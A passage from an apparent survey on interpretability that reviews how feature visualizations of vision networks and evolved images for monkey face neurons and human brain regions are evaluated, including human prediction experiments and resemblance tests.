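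The two photographs rank the units in the same order, so their correlation is 1. The visualization's correlation with each photograph is only 0.34, although it activates exactly the two units that matter. Leaving out the sofa lowers the score here, even though it is supposed to be an advantage of optimization.

A misleading visualization can also pass the test. *Don't trust your eyes* gives the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained only on photographs of cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the unit ignores cows. The researchers therefore present the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

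A better comparison would weight each activation by how much it contributes to the unit under study. *VITAL* uses such weights when it creates visualizations. In one example, an earlier unit responded strongly to a photograph's background but was irrelevant to the unit under study, which detected ears.

Differences in position could also lower the scores. The comparison counts each channel separately at every position in the image, which gives the largest layer 802,816 activations. Visualizations often repeat a pattern across the whole image, while a photograph may show it once, so the same channels could be active in different places. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much this matters.

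The result also comes from the last layer of one network. It may not apply to units such as the curve detectors, which are much closer to the pixels and whose interpretation has independent support from photographs and weights.

### Later methods

*Don't trust your eyes* recommends this test for any new visualization method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that its developers tested in a similar way. Their search starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximizes

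f(x) − λ · |a(x) − a(x₀)|

where a(x) is the list of activations in one of the network's layers, usually an early one. The penalty keeps the network's processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph.

Ordinary visualizations again did badly when measured by a different correlation, averaged over all layers. The new images did well, and on average they resembled photographs of the same category even more than those photographs resembled each other.

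An image that exaggerates what a category's photographs have in common could easily score higher than the photographs themselves. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part shared by the whole category and an equally variable part unique to that photograph. Two photographs will then have a correlation of 0.5, but the shared part alone will have a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them.

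Much of this success is built into the method, because it starts from a photograph and penalizes unnatural activations. With an extremely large λ, the search would return the original photograph, which would pass the test without explaining anything. With λ = 0, the results resembled ordinary visualizations. Intermediate values of λ scored best, because a strong penalty kept activations in the early layers natural but lowered the scores in later layers.

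A visualization that follows a natural processing path can still be misinterpreted. In *Feature Accentuation*, researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to maximize the score for "school bus". The result contained features of a bus, although the network had not associated the iguana with buses. The paper therefore recommends combining the image with a map of the regions that affected the unit.

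Other methods have also brought visualizations closer to photographs inside the network. Fel and colleagues measured the distance between visualizations and photographs of the intended category in the intermediate layers of three networks, and found that it was 19% to 40% smaller for MACO than for the 2017 method. This is an improvement, but it can't be converted into the score described above without distances for photographs of other categories.

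*VITAL*, which imitates the activations of real images, plots late-layer activations in ResNet50 for five dog breeds. The *VITAL* images fall among the photographs of the correct breeds, while images from the 2017 method cluster at a single point away from all the photographs. Like *Feature Accentuation*, *VITAL* partly optimizes for the resemblance that such a comparison measures.

Making visualizations less extreme does not seem to help. According to *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), stopping the search at the activation level a photograph reaches produces images that hardly resemble meaningful features.

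Natural processing may not always be desirable, either. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats Fel and colleagues' warning that an informative visualization may have to look unnatural. If a network recognized cows mostly by a faint texture in the grass, an image of that texture alone would be very informative, but it could still fail the test because photographs of cows activate many other units.

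Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use feature visualization to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They also recommend combining it with other methods, including dataset examples, though they note that someone with access to a network can manipulate those too. Following this advice, a researcher who gets a picture of fur has good reason to collect photographs with and without fur and measure the unit's response to them. A second picture of fur from the same procedure would add much less, because anything misleading about the procedure could affect both.

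## Experiments in which people predict a network's responses

If a picture of fur tells you what activates a unit, it should help you predict how the unit will respond to photographs you haven't seen before. The theorem about maxima rules out a guarantee, but researchers can still measure how often people get it right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, defines the utility of an explanation in this way:

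utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people are right 50% of the time by guessing and 80% of the time with a visualization, the visualization's utility is 0.3. A visualization that looks meaningful but leaves their accuracy at 50% has a utility of zero.

### Choosing between two photographs

Judy Borowski and colleagues ran the first such experiment on units in the middle of a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel of Inception-V1 strongly and one that activated it very little. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that also activated the channel strongly, and the other side showed nine that activated it very little. The reference images were either visualizations made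 with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet. Participants chose which of the two photographs they thought activated the channel more, rated their confidence, and then learned whether they were right.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with visualizations, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no reference images. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that photographs helped people more than visualizations did.

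In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with visualizations and 91% with photographs. Accuracy with photographs was close to that in the first experiment, but the benefit of visualizations was smaller. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, as readers of papers often do, they were right 65% of the time with a visualization and 73% with a photograph.

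Participants who knew about convolutional networks did not do significantly better than those who didn't. Participants also did not do significantly better on channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones. This is some reassurance about the case studies, which all concerned hand-picked units, but the experiments had so few participants that they could easily have missed a modest difference.

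Photographs may have had an unfair advantage as reference images, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to understand how units respond to natural images, and that advocates of feature visualization see its independence from photographs as a strength. This is a good reason to test people on photographs, but the gap might still exist because visualizations are harder to use, rather than because they contain less information about the unit.

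A more serious limitation is that the test photographs came from the extremes of each channel's activation. The researchers chose them to find out how well people could do under the best conditions. Of the two fur units described earlier, one responds only to images that are nearly all fur, and the other responds even to small patches. For both units, someone who assumed that more fur means more activation would always choose correctly between a photograph full of fur and one with none, without knowing that the units differ.

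### Covering part of a photograph

Photographs that activate a unit can include things it doesn't respond to, such as the branch under a bird. Optimized images are supposed to leave these out. If they do, they should be especially helpful for predicting how the unit's activation changes when part of a photograph is covered. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Photographs of dogs show the eyes and the rest of the face together, so they don't reveal which matters, but a visualization might show only eyes. Someone who had seen it could predict that covering the eyes would lower the activation more than covering the rest of the face.

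Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualizations help people predict how covering part of an image changes a unit's activation. They used Inception-V1 and 323 online workers. For each unit, they took a photograph that activated it strongly and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square 90 pixels wide. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. Each person saw only one kind of reference image, and 50 people saw each kind. The two lead researchers also took the test.

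| Reference images | Online workers | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Visualizations | 67–68% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most important part | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The paper gives both 67% and 68% for visualizations. By the survey's definition, the visualizations had a utility of about 0.08, and the alternatives did essentially as well. Some simple rules that ignore the unit were almost as good. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy in which the square hid the plainer region.

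The experiment provides no evidence that visualizations help people separate causes from correlates better than photographs do. However, many trials probably didn't require such a fine distinction. The square that lowered the activation least could be anywhere, including on an empty patch of sky. If one copy hides a dog's head and the other hides some sky, photographs of dogs are enough to choose correctly. A more demanding test would cover the eyes in one copy and an equal area of the face in the other. Zimmermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a square of fixed size can't always precisely cover the part that matters.

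Fel and colleagues used the same kind of task and found that MACO images helped people but images from the 2017 method did not. They tested output units of three networks, and people found the vision transformer harder to predict than the two convolutional networks. But the study had no group that saw photographs, so it doesn't establish whether MACO images are better than photographs, the simplest alternative.

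### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Networks have improved greatly since Inception-V1, and their units might also have become easier to understand. A larger network has room for more features to have their own unit, which should reduce superposition. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by repeating the two-photograph task with nine networks. The smallest was Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks.

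None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception-V1. With photographs as reference images, people scored about 80% for all nine networks. Visualizations helped less than photographs for every network, and they tended to help less for more accurate classifiers. Part of that decline may come from the visualization method, since researchers had developed it mainly on Inception-V1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but could not reconsider every choice.

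One of the networks was adversarially trained. Using visualizations, people predicted its units' responses significantly better than those of an ordinary network of the same design, and better than those of every other network except Inception-V1. This fits the argument that visualizations of robust networks are more trustworthy, although photographs were still far more helpful.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by using test images at around the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of the most extreme photographs in ImageNet. People's accuracy fell almost to chance when the reference images were visualizations. It also fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and continued to fall as the test images became less extreme.

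This is probably the most damaging result for feature visualization in any of these experiments, because a researcher who uses a picture to understand a unit usually wants to know about more than a handful of images out of a million. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so they expected units to behave similarly at their highest activations and at slightly lower ones. The curve detectors also suggest that units can do this, since they responded to imperfect curves at lower activations. If units did respond to different things in the two ranges, no reference image from the extreme could help with the lower one. The harder test covered only two networks, neither of them Inception-V1, so visualizations of Inception-V1's units might do better.

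### Replacing the participants with software

Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 this way would cost around $25,000, according to the 2023 study, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), gave the two-photograph task to software that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each test photograph, the software calculates

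average similarity to the strongly activating references − average similarity to the weakly activating references

and favours the photograph with the higher result. Suppose the strongly activating references show stripes. A photograph of a zebra might have an average similarity of 0.7 to them and 0.2 to the others, a difference of 0.5. A photograph of a lake might score 0.3 and 0.4, a difference of −0.1, so the software would choose the zebra.

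With photographs as references, the software's scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that random variation in people's answers allows. The researchers also used the software to pick the easiest and hardest units in two networks, then tested those units on 236 new participants, who found the first group much easier. They then applied the software to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units.

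The software simply compares pictures with pictures, without forming a hypothesis such as "this unit detects stripes", yet it does well and badly on the same units as people do. People may therefore also solve many trials by overall resemblance, without working out what the unit responds to. That would help to explain why photographs are better references than visualizations, because a photograph usually looks more like another photograph than like a visualization.

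Other automatic methods also need checking against people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared several automatic measures of explanation quality with experiments on people, and concluded that the measures did not reflect what makes an explanation useful to a person. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes automatic measures of how clear a unit's example images are and how many distinct meanings they have, and compares these measures with people's judgements. For features from sparse autoencoders, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that a language model typically writes a description of each feature, but the description is still tested with a prediction task.

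### VITAL and ratings of resemblance

Because photographs are helpful, one approach is to make visualizations more like them. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) does this by imitating the activations of real images. To visualize a category, it uses 50 photographs of that category. For a unit in the middle of the network, it uses 50 small pieces of photographs that activate the unit strongly.

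For each channel in several layers, the method lists the activations at all positions in a reference image and sorts them from lowest to highest. It then averages the sorted lists and changes the new image until its own sorted list is similar. Suppose a channel has four positions, and two reference images produce these activations:

- First image: 8, 0, 2, 0, which becomes 0, 0, 2, 8 when sorted
- Second image: 0, 4, 0, 6, which becomes 0, 0, 4, 6 when sorted

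The average is 0, 0, 3, 7. A visualization that repeats the same pattern everywhere might produce 7, 7, 7, 7, which matches poorly. One that produces 0, 7, 3, 0 matches perfectly, because sorting discards position. Matching the sorted values discourages the repetition common in other visualizations, but the loss of position also helps explain why the method has trouble with the arrangement of complex objects, such as ambulances.

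*VITAL* asked 58 people to judge visualizations made by its method and by competing methods. Participants rated how well a visualization of a category matched the category's name, and how well a visualization of an inner unit matched images that strongly activated that unit. They also described visualizations in their own words, and software measured how close the descriptions were to the correct category. *VITAL*'s method did better than the others on all three measures.

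The ratings measure resemblance, not how well people predict the network's responses. An ordinary photograph of a dog would get the highest rating for resembling the word "dog", however the network responded to it. Matching a unit's reference images is an even less independent test, because the method uses strongly activating images to create the visualization. If those images all contained an irrelevant branch, a visualization with a branch would match them better. The developers try to prevent this by weighting activations by their relevance to the unit, but resemblance ratings can't show whether they succeeded. The free descriptions are more informative because participants had no label to guide them, but they still only show whether people recognize the category, not whether they know which of its features the network uses.

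A separate study with 42 people did test prediction, using the task with covered photographs. For nine inner units of ResNet50, participants were right 95% of the time with *VITAL*, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. These differences are encouraging but small. The percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, in which case the gap between *VITAL* and MACO is eight answers. The scores are also much higher than the 67% or 68% for visualizations in the 2021 study, so the trials may have been easier. Like the MACO study, this one did not compare the visualizations with photographs. The developers also did not report results without reference images, so we can't calculate the utility of the visualizations.

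### Guessing the labels of adversarial images

People can also try to guess which category a network assigns to a synthetic image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this with 48 abstract images, produced by an evolutionary search, that a network called AlexNet classified as familiar objects. The search works much like feature visualization, repeatedly changing an image to raise the network's score for a category. About 200 people saw each image with two labels, the network's and a random one from another image, and guessed which was the network's. They were right 74% of the time.

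In other experiments, participants chose from all 48 labels at once, or matched labels to images that looked like television static. Zhou and Firestone report that, across their experiments, 81% to 98% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. They conclude that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how networks classify such images.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results and reached a very different conclusion. With 48 labels to choose from, guessing would give an average of one correct answer in 48. The original analysis therefore counted anyone who got two or more right as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who got one right. By this method, about 45% of people wearing blindfolds would agree with the network. The average participant chose the network's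 label for only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants agreed with it on even half of them.

Dujmović and colleagues' own experiments suggest how people did better than chance at choosing a network's label. AlexNet classified one image, which contained a bright orange curve, as a volcano. If the other labels are random, "volcano" may be the only one that fits something orange and curved. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit it about equally well. For ten such images, participants chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Another group, given random alternatives, chose it 49.8% of the time. Participants also did no better than chance on new static-like images that the researchers generated to fool two networks.

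The original 74% result still stands, but it mostly shows that people can rule out labels that don't fit the colours and shapes. Zhou and Firestone tried to rule out such superficial matching by offering the network's second choice as the alternative, and people still preferred its first choice. But AlexNet was more than 99% confident in its first choice, so, as Dujmović and colleagues point out, its second choice was not necessarily a strong competitor. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later found, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), that even subtle adversarial changes to photographs can affect people's judgements.

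Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People have separate concepts for these, while a classifier can only pick the label that fits best. The distinction applies to feature visualizations too, because someone who says that a visualization "looks like a dog" may mean only that "dog" is the best available word.

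### Prediction as a standard

A correct prediction can rest on the wrong idea. Suppose a unit responds to branches, but someone who has seen its reference images thinks it responds to birds. Whether they notice their mistake depends on the test photographs:

| Test photographs | Their choice | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| A bird on a branch, and an empty street | The bird | The bird |
| A bird on a lawn, and a bare branch | The bird | The branch |

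They would score 95% if 95 of 100 pairs were like the first, and 50% if half were like the second. Most pairs of ordinary photographs are of the first kind, because birds and branches often appear together. A high score on such pairs shows that someone can predict the unit's responses to similar photographs, which is useful, but not that they know what causes those responses. Researchers could learn more by asking people to write down what they think a unit detects, then choosing pairs for which the competing descriptions predict different answers.

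Failure is also ambiguous, because people may be unable to use an accurate image. A linear unit's best image shows its weights exactly, but if the weights had no visible pattern, the image would look like static. People would then do no better than guess, since nobody can multiply 150,528 pairs of numbers in their head. A computer could use the same image to predict the unit's responses very well.

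Some evidence suggests that viewers contribute to the poor results for real visualizations. In the 2021 experiment with covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how often participants gave the same answers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People who saw visualizations scored only 0.14, compared with 0.33 for people who saw photographs and 0.28 for people who saw no reference images. People seem to have read the same visualizations differently, as you would expect given how much the interpretation of ambiguous images depends on the viewer. Practice might make their readings more consistent, since accuracy improved over just eight trials in Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static-like images.

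Written descriptions would also help to explain why a participant predicts poorly. If a participant writes "fur" after seeing a visualization, people who haven't seen it could label the test photographs for fur. If their labels predicted the activations well but the participant did not, the participant understood the visualization but applied that understanding badly. If the labels predicted poorly, either the participant misread the visualization or it was misleading, and comparing several viewers' descriptions would help to decide which.

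Visualizations also have uses besides prediction. The 2026 survey proposes measuring how much an explanation raises the probability that people fix a model's error. The pictures of dumbbells with arms attached revealed a problem with a network, although nobody used them to predict activations. A method that does badly on average in the two-photograph task could still be worth running if it occasionally exposes a mistake like this and researchers then confirm it on photographs.

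Someone who could predict the fur unit's response to every photograph would still need a theory of content to say whether its response to the spoon was a mistake.

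## Synthetic images that drive neurons in the brain

When a visualization of a network unit shows fur, researchers usually have no earlier knowledge of the unit to check it against. Neuroscientists know much more about some neurons. Decades ago, Charles Gross and colleagues found neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual system, that respond more strongly to faces than to hands or other objects. Later researchers found that these neurons cluster in small patches, in much the same places in each animal. If activation maximization on a face neuron produced a face, that would be some reason to trust the pictures it produces for units nobody has studied.

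### Searching without a gradient

Researchers can't calculate a gradient for a neuron, because they don't know the strengths of all the connections between the eye and the cell. They could estimate one by making one change to an image at a time and counting the neuron's spikes, the electrical pulses it sends to other cells. But with an image generator whose code has 4,096 numbers, testing each number separately would take 4,096 images, or about 17 minutes at four images per second, for a single step of the search.

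Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluate a method that needs no gradient. It works as a closed loop, in which the neuron's responses determine which images the monkey sees next:

1. The generator turns a set of random codes into images.
2. The monkey sees each image briefly while electrodes record the neuron's spikes.
3. A genetic algorithm keeps the codes whose images produced the most spikes, then combines and slightly alters them to make new codes.
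4. The generator turns the new codes into images, and the process repeats until the firing rate stops rising.

Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream on network units, which let them compare its images with more than 1.4 million photographs. One unit had been trained to respond to goldfish. The photograph that activated it most showed a goldfish and produced an activation of 40.55, while XDream reached 72.42 after 10,000 images. Showing a monkey that many images at four per second would take about 42 minutes.

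Starting from different random codes usually changed the final activation by less than 10% but produced visibly different images. In the later layers, an image generated from the midpoint between two of these images' codes activated the unit less than either image did. The unit's activation may therefore have several separate peaks, or one long, curved ridge. In either case, an evolved image is only one of many that would drive the unit about equally well.

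Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, had already used the method on monkeys. The evolved images drove neurons more strongly than large numbers of photographs did. A new image's similarity to a neuron's evolved image also helped predict how strongly the neuron would respond to the new image.

### Images evolved for face neurons

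Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, asked whether images that XDream evolved for face neurons look like faces. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

(F − N)/(F + N)

where F is its average response to faces and N its average response to other objects, both after subtracting its background firing rate. They counted a neuron as a face neuron if this was above 0.5, which usually means that faces produced more than three times the response that other objects did. Their main analysis used 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for neurons that responded less to faces than to other objects.

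The images evolved for face neurons drove them about as strongly as photographs of faces did, and sometimes more strongly. One neuron fired 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces and 18 above it for monkey faces, but 4 below it for other objects. It fired 64 spikes per second above its background rate for the last set of evolved images.

Bardon and colleagues then showed the images to people online without telling them where the images came from. In the first of six experiments, people described each image in one word. For images evolved to activate face neurons, the most common answers included "monkey" (14%), "dog" (5%), "art" (5%), "animal" (4%) and "face" (4%).

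The 4% is less striking than it seems, because people rarely describe a photograph of a person as a "face". For the face photographs, the most common answers were "woman", "man" and "girl", and only about 7% were "face". Someone who answered "monkey" may also have seen a monkey's face. The later experiments, which asked about faces directly, are more informative:

| Images | "Is there a face in this image?" (yes) | How face-like, from 1 to 5 |
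|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Stylized photographs of faces | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The stylized photographs were a control for the generator, which can't produce realistic pictures. Bardon and colleagues made each one by searching for the generator's closest match to a photograph. People still recognized most of the faces, so the low scores for the evolved images can't be due only to the generator's style. The control doesn't show that a genetic algorithm working from noisy spikes could easily have found such a face. But the evolved images drove the neurons as strongly as faces did, so a face neuron can respond strongly to an image that people wouldn't call a face.

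The evolved images did have something in common with faces. When people chose from five categories that included "face", they picked "face" 44% of the time for images evolved for face neurons and 27% of the time for the other evolved images; chance was 20%. When asked to click on the mouth, they agreed slightly more about its position in images evolved for face neurons than in the others, but much less than they did for real faces.

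Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features that tend to occur in faces, and do not represent the category "face". The first part of this conclusion has good support. Across photographs, face neurons tended to fire more for images that people rated as more face-like, but the evolved images produced high firing rates despite low ratings.

The second part depends on a theory of content. Bardon and colleagues assume that a neuron that represented faces would respond only to faces, which rules out misrepresentation. On a theory like Millikan's, a face neuron might represent faces and misrepresent the evolved image as a face. Bardon and colleagues allow that these neurons may have the function of detecting faces, but point out that testing this would require interfering with the neurons, not just recording what activates them.

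The neurons were also in monkeys, while people rated the images. People gave photographs of monkey faces average ratings of at least 3, so the evolved images are unlikely to have been ordinary monkey faces that people failed to recognize as faces. But a monkey might still see a face in a pattern where a person doesn't. Bardon and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a population of neurons might represent faces even if no single neuron does.

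### Illusory faces

People often see faces in objects such as electrical outlets and handbags. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, used photographs of such objects to test whether face neurons respond to the same things that make people see a face. They recorded from eight monkeys and compared responses to each illusory face with responses to a photograph of the same kind of object that didn't look like a face.

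Face neurons responded more to the illusory faces than to the matching objects, but how face-like an image looked to people explained only about 0% to 2% of the variation in the neurons' responses to different illusory faces.

The researchers then cut each picture into quarters. They shuffled the quarters in some pictures, which kept the parts but destroyed the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth. They also showed quarters on their own, including those with the "eyes". The table shows how much of the original difference between illusory faces and matching objects remained.

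| Picture | Neurons in central inferotemporal cortex | Neurons in anterior inferotemporal cortex | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quarters shuffled | 37% | 57% | 15% |
| "Eye" quarters alone | 75% | 78% | 16% |

An "eye" in these pictures might be an egg yolk or a hole in a belt, neither of which looks like an eye on its own. The neurons distinguished these parts from the matching parts of other objects nearly as well as they did the whole pictures, while people needed to see how the parts were arranged. Shuffling the parts affected the neurons more than isolating the eyes did, possibly because shuffling moved the parts and created new arrangements.

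Recognizable faces always come with the low-level features that let people recognize them. These pictures partly avoid that problem because their eye-like parts occurred without a face, and most of the neurons' selectivity remained. Sharma and colleagues also fitted a computer model only to the neurons' responses to ordinary objects, and it predicted which neurons would respond more to illusory faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues found in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* that a neuron's responses to hundreds of non-face objects predicted how selective it was for faces.

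This is stronger evidence for the role of local features than the evolved images alone, because the researchers controlled which parts each picture contained. But it also compares monkeys' neurons with human perception. Monkeys tend to look at illusory faces, which might suggest that they see them as faces, but they also look at small round things in general. Sharma and colleagues therefore leave open whether the neurons' responses differ from what monkeys perceive or monkeys perceive the pictures differently from us. Showing the same pictures to people while recording from face-selective areas of their brains would help settle this.

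### Two generators for the same neuron

Every XDream image also depends on the generator. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, examined the generator's influence by running two searches at once for the same recording site in a monkey's brain. One search used DeePSim, the type of generator in XDream, which tends to produce textures and fragments. The other used BigGAN, which learned to produce realistic pictures of objects in the ImageNet categories. They mixed the two sets of images so that changes in the monkey's attention or the recording quality would affect both searches.

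They analysed 154 of these paired searches in two monkeys. At one site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass. The two kinds of image produced similar firing rates. A researcher who had used only BigGAN might have concluded that the site responded to birds, an idea the DeePSim image might never have suggested. Both images contained a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the BigGAN image.

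The searches covered V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and two later areas, V4 and then the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT). A search counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its starting level.

| Area | Successful texture searches | Successful object searches |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

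The V1 result fits earlier findings that V1 neurons respond to small features such as edges at particular angles. BigGAN can't easily change an edge in one place without changing the whole object. In PIT, the best images from the two generators produced similar firing rates.

The success rates alone could be misleading because BigGAN's first images already produced higher firing rates than DeePSim's, which left BigGAN less room for improvement. But in V1 and V4, DeePSim's final texture images also produced higher firing rates than BigGAN's final object images. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that BigGAN might be harder to search, but they point out that this should have given DeePSim an advantage in PIT too.

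#### Shared features or unrelated ones

A site that responds equally to a brown surface and a bird might be responding to a local feature that both contain, or it might respond to unrelated things, as a polysemantic unit does. Wang and Ponce favour the local feature, for two main reasons.

They first estimated which parts of the images mattered by testing how well an image network's features at each position in a 13 by 13 grid predicted the site's firing rate. This produced a map for each search. The two maps from the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different sites.

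They also used a network to measure how similar the final images were. Pairs of images evolved for the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for pairs evolved for different sites.

Both differences are statistically significant but small. The similarity scores had a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the gap of 0.017 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If you picked one pair of images from the same site and another pair from different sites, the pair from the same site would be more similar only about 56% of the time. The maps also show only where the important features were, so a site that responded mainly to the left side of an image could produce similar maps for two unrelated features on the left.

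A small shared feature might have little effect on the similarity of whole images, so these numbers are compatible with both Wang and Ponce's explanation and unrelated features at many sites. Most of the recordings picked up several nearby neurons together, so the surface and the bird could have activated different neurons at the same site. Researchers could test directly whether the curved edge drives the responses by removing it from both images, or showing it alone, and measuring the firing rate again.

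#### Peaks and slopes

Wang and Ponce also tested whether the evolved images were at a peak in neural response. After a BigGAN search, they changed the final image gradually in various directions and recorded the responses. When the search had raised the firing rate substantially, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steady slope. When it had not, the figures were 25% and 36%.

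If the firing rate is still rising at the final image, a further change in the same direction would probably raise it again, so the image is only the point where the search stopped. Even an image at a true peak can omit a lot about how the neuron responds. *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017) describes constructed faces that looked drastically different but produced identical responses in a single face neuron. You would expect this from a neuron that responds to only one combination of facial features, much as a linear unit's output doesn't change when its input moves at right angles to its filter.

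#### The same searches on artificial networks

Wang and Ponce ran the same kind of paired search on the units of artificial networks. As in the brain, the two images for one unit were more similar than images for different units. But the texture generator produced higher activations in every layer, even the final one, where each unit stands for an object category. In one network, this advantage was smaller in the last layers than in earlier ones, but it did not disappear the way it did in PIT.

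A search that works well on neurons in PIT may therefore give a different impression of a network unit, and vice versa. Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators in experiments on neurons to avoid mistaking a generator's biases for a neuron's tuning, and the same precaution makes sense for networks.

### Images for regions of the human brain

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in people's brains, so they mostly rely on fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. It divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. To make images that strongly activate a region, researchers usually fit a model that predicts the region's response to any picture, then apply activation maximization to the model. As *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* explains, they can then test the prediction by showing the images to a real subject.

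Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, did this with people. They used Inception V3, a successor to Inception-V1, and fitted a weighted sum of its activations to each voxel's responses to film clips. They then optimized images to maximize the weighted sum, using an activation maximization method based on the 2017 article. Images for voxels in face-selective areas contained eyes and mouths, and those for scene-selective areas contained what looked like buildings and streets.

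They also made images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In four of the five regions, the images made for that region produced the highest response. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person, but only in the fusiform face area, a face-selective region, for the other. In another experiment, they used data from four people to make images, which they showed to four others. Three of the five regions responded significantly more to the images made for them.

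These results show that the images can drive the intended regions in real brains, including those of people whose data was not used to build the model, but not which part of an image caused the response. A picture for the fusiform face area might contain eyes and a faint texture, and the scanner would record a single response to both.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximization to seven regions of TRIBE v2, a model that predicts human brain activity. Images for V1 had small edges at various angles, and the patterns became larger and more organized towards V4. All five images for the face area contained facial features, which could not have come from a trained image generator because the search didn't use one. Images for MT, an area that responds to motion, had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the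 search could produce only still images.

The result for a scene-selective area was less clear. The images for this area contained straight, parallel lines, which might suggest buildings, but the paper does not interpret them as scenes. This caution is sensible because someone who already knows what an area responds to can easily see it in an ambiguous picture.

The clearest face came from a search that reached a lower predicted activation in the face area than the highest-scoring search. Colour images reached about the same activation as grey ones, but partly through fine texture that didn't look like part of a face. The paper therefore recommends choosing representative images by eye instead of by activation. That may give more recognizable pictures, but the researcher's expectations then help determine the result, so images chosen because they look like faces are weak evidence that the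 area responds to faces.

TRIBE v2's responses are also only predictions, and nobody showed these images to people in a scanner. One synthetic image produced a higher predicted response than ordinary pictures of faces, but that comparison used just one photograph and one drawing. The agreement with known selectivity is mainly evidence that the model has learned something about how the visual system works.

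Generators can influence images even more strongly when the images are made to drive brain regions. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* uses BigGAN to make 100 images in each of 1,000 ImageNet categories, finds the categories with the best predicted responses, and then improves images within those categories. ImageNet has no separate category for human faces, so a search for images that drive a face area has to start from some other kind of object.

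#### Removing the concept from the picture

*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether brain regions that respond strongly to a concept also respond specifically to it. For each of 260 concepts, a system generated pictures of the concept, edited the concept out of some of them, and generated pictures of related things. To remove text, for example, it replaced the writing on a sign with shapes and left the rest of the picture unchanged. A model then predicted each voxel's response to the pictures.

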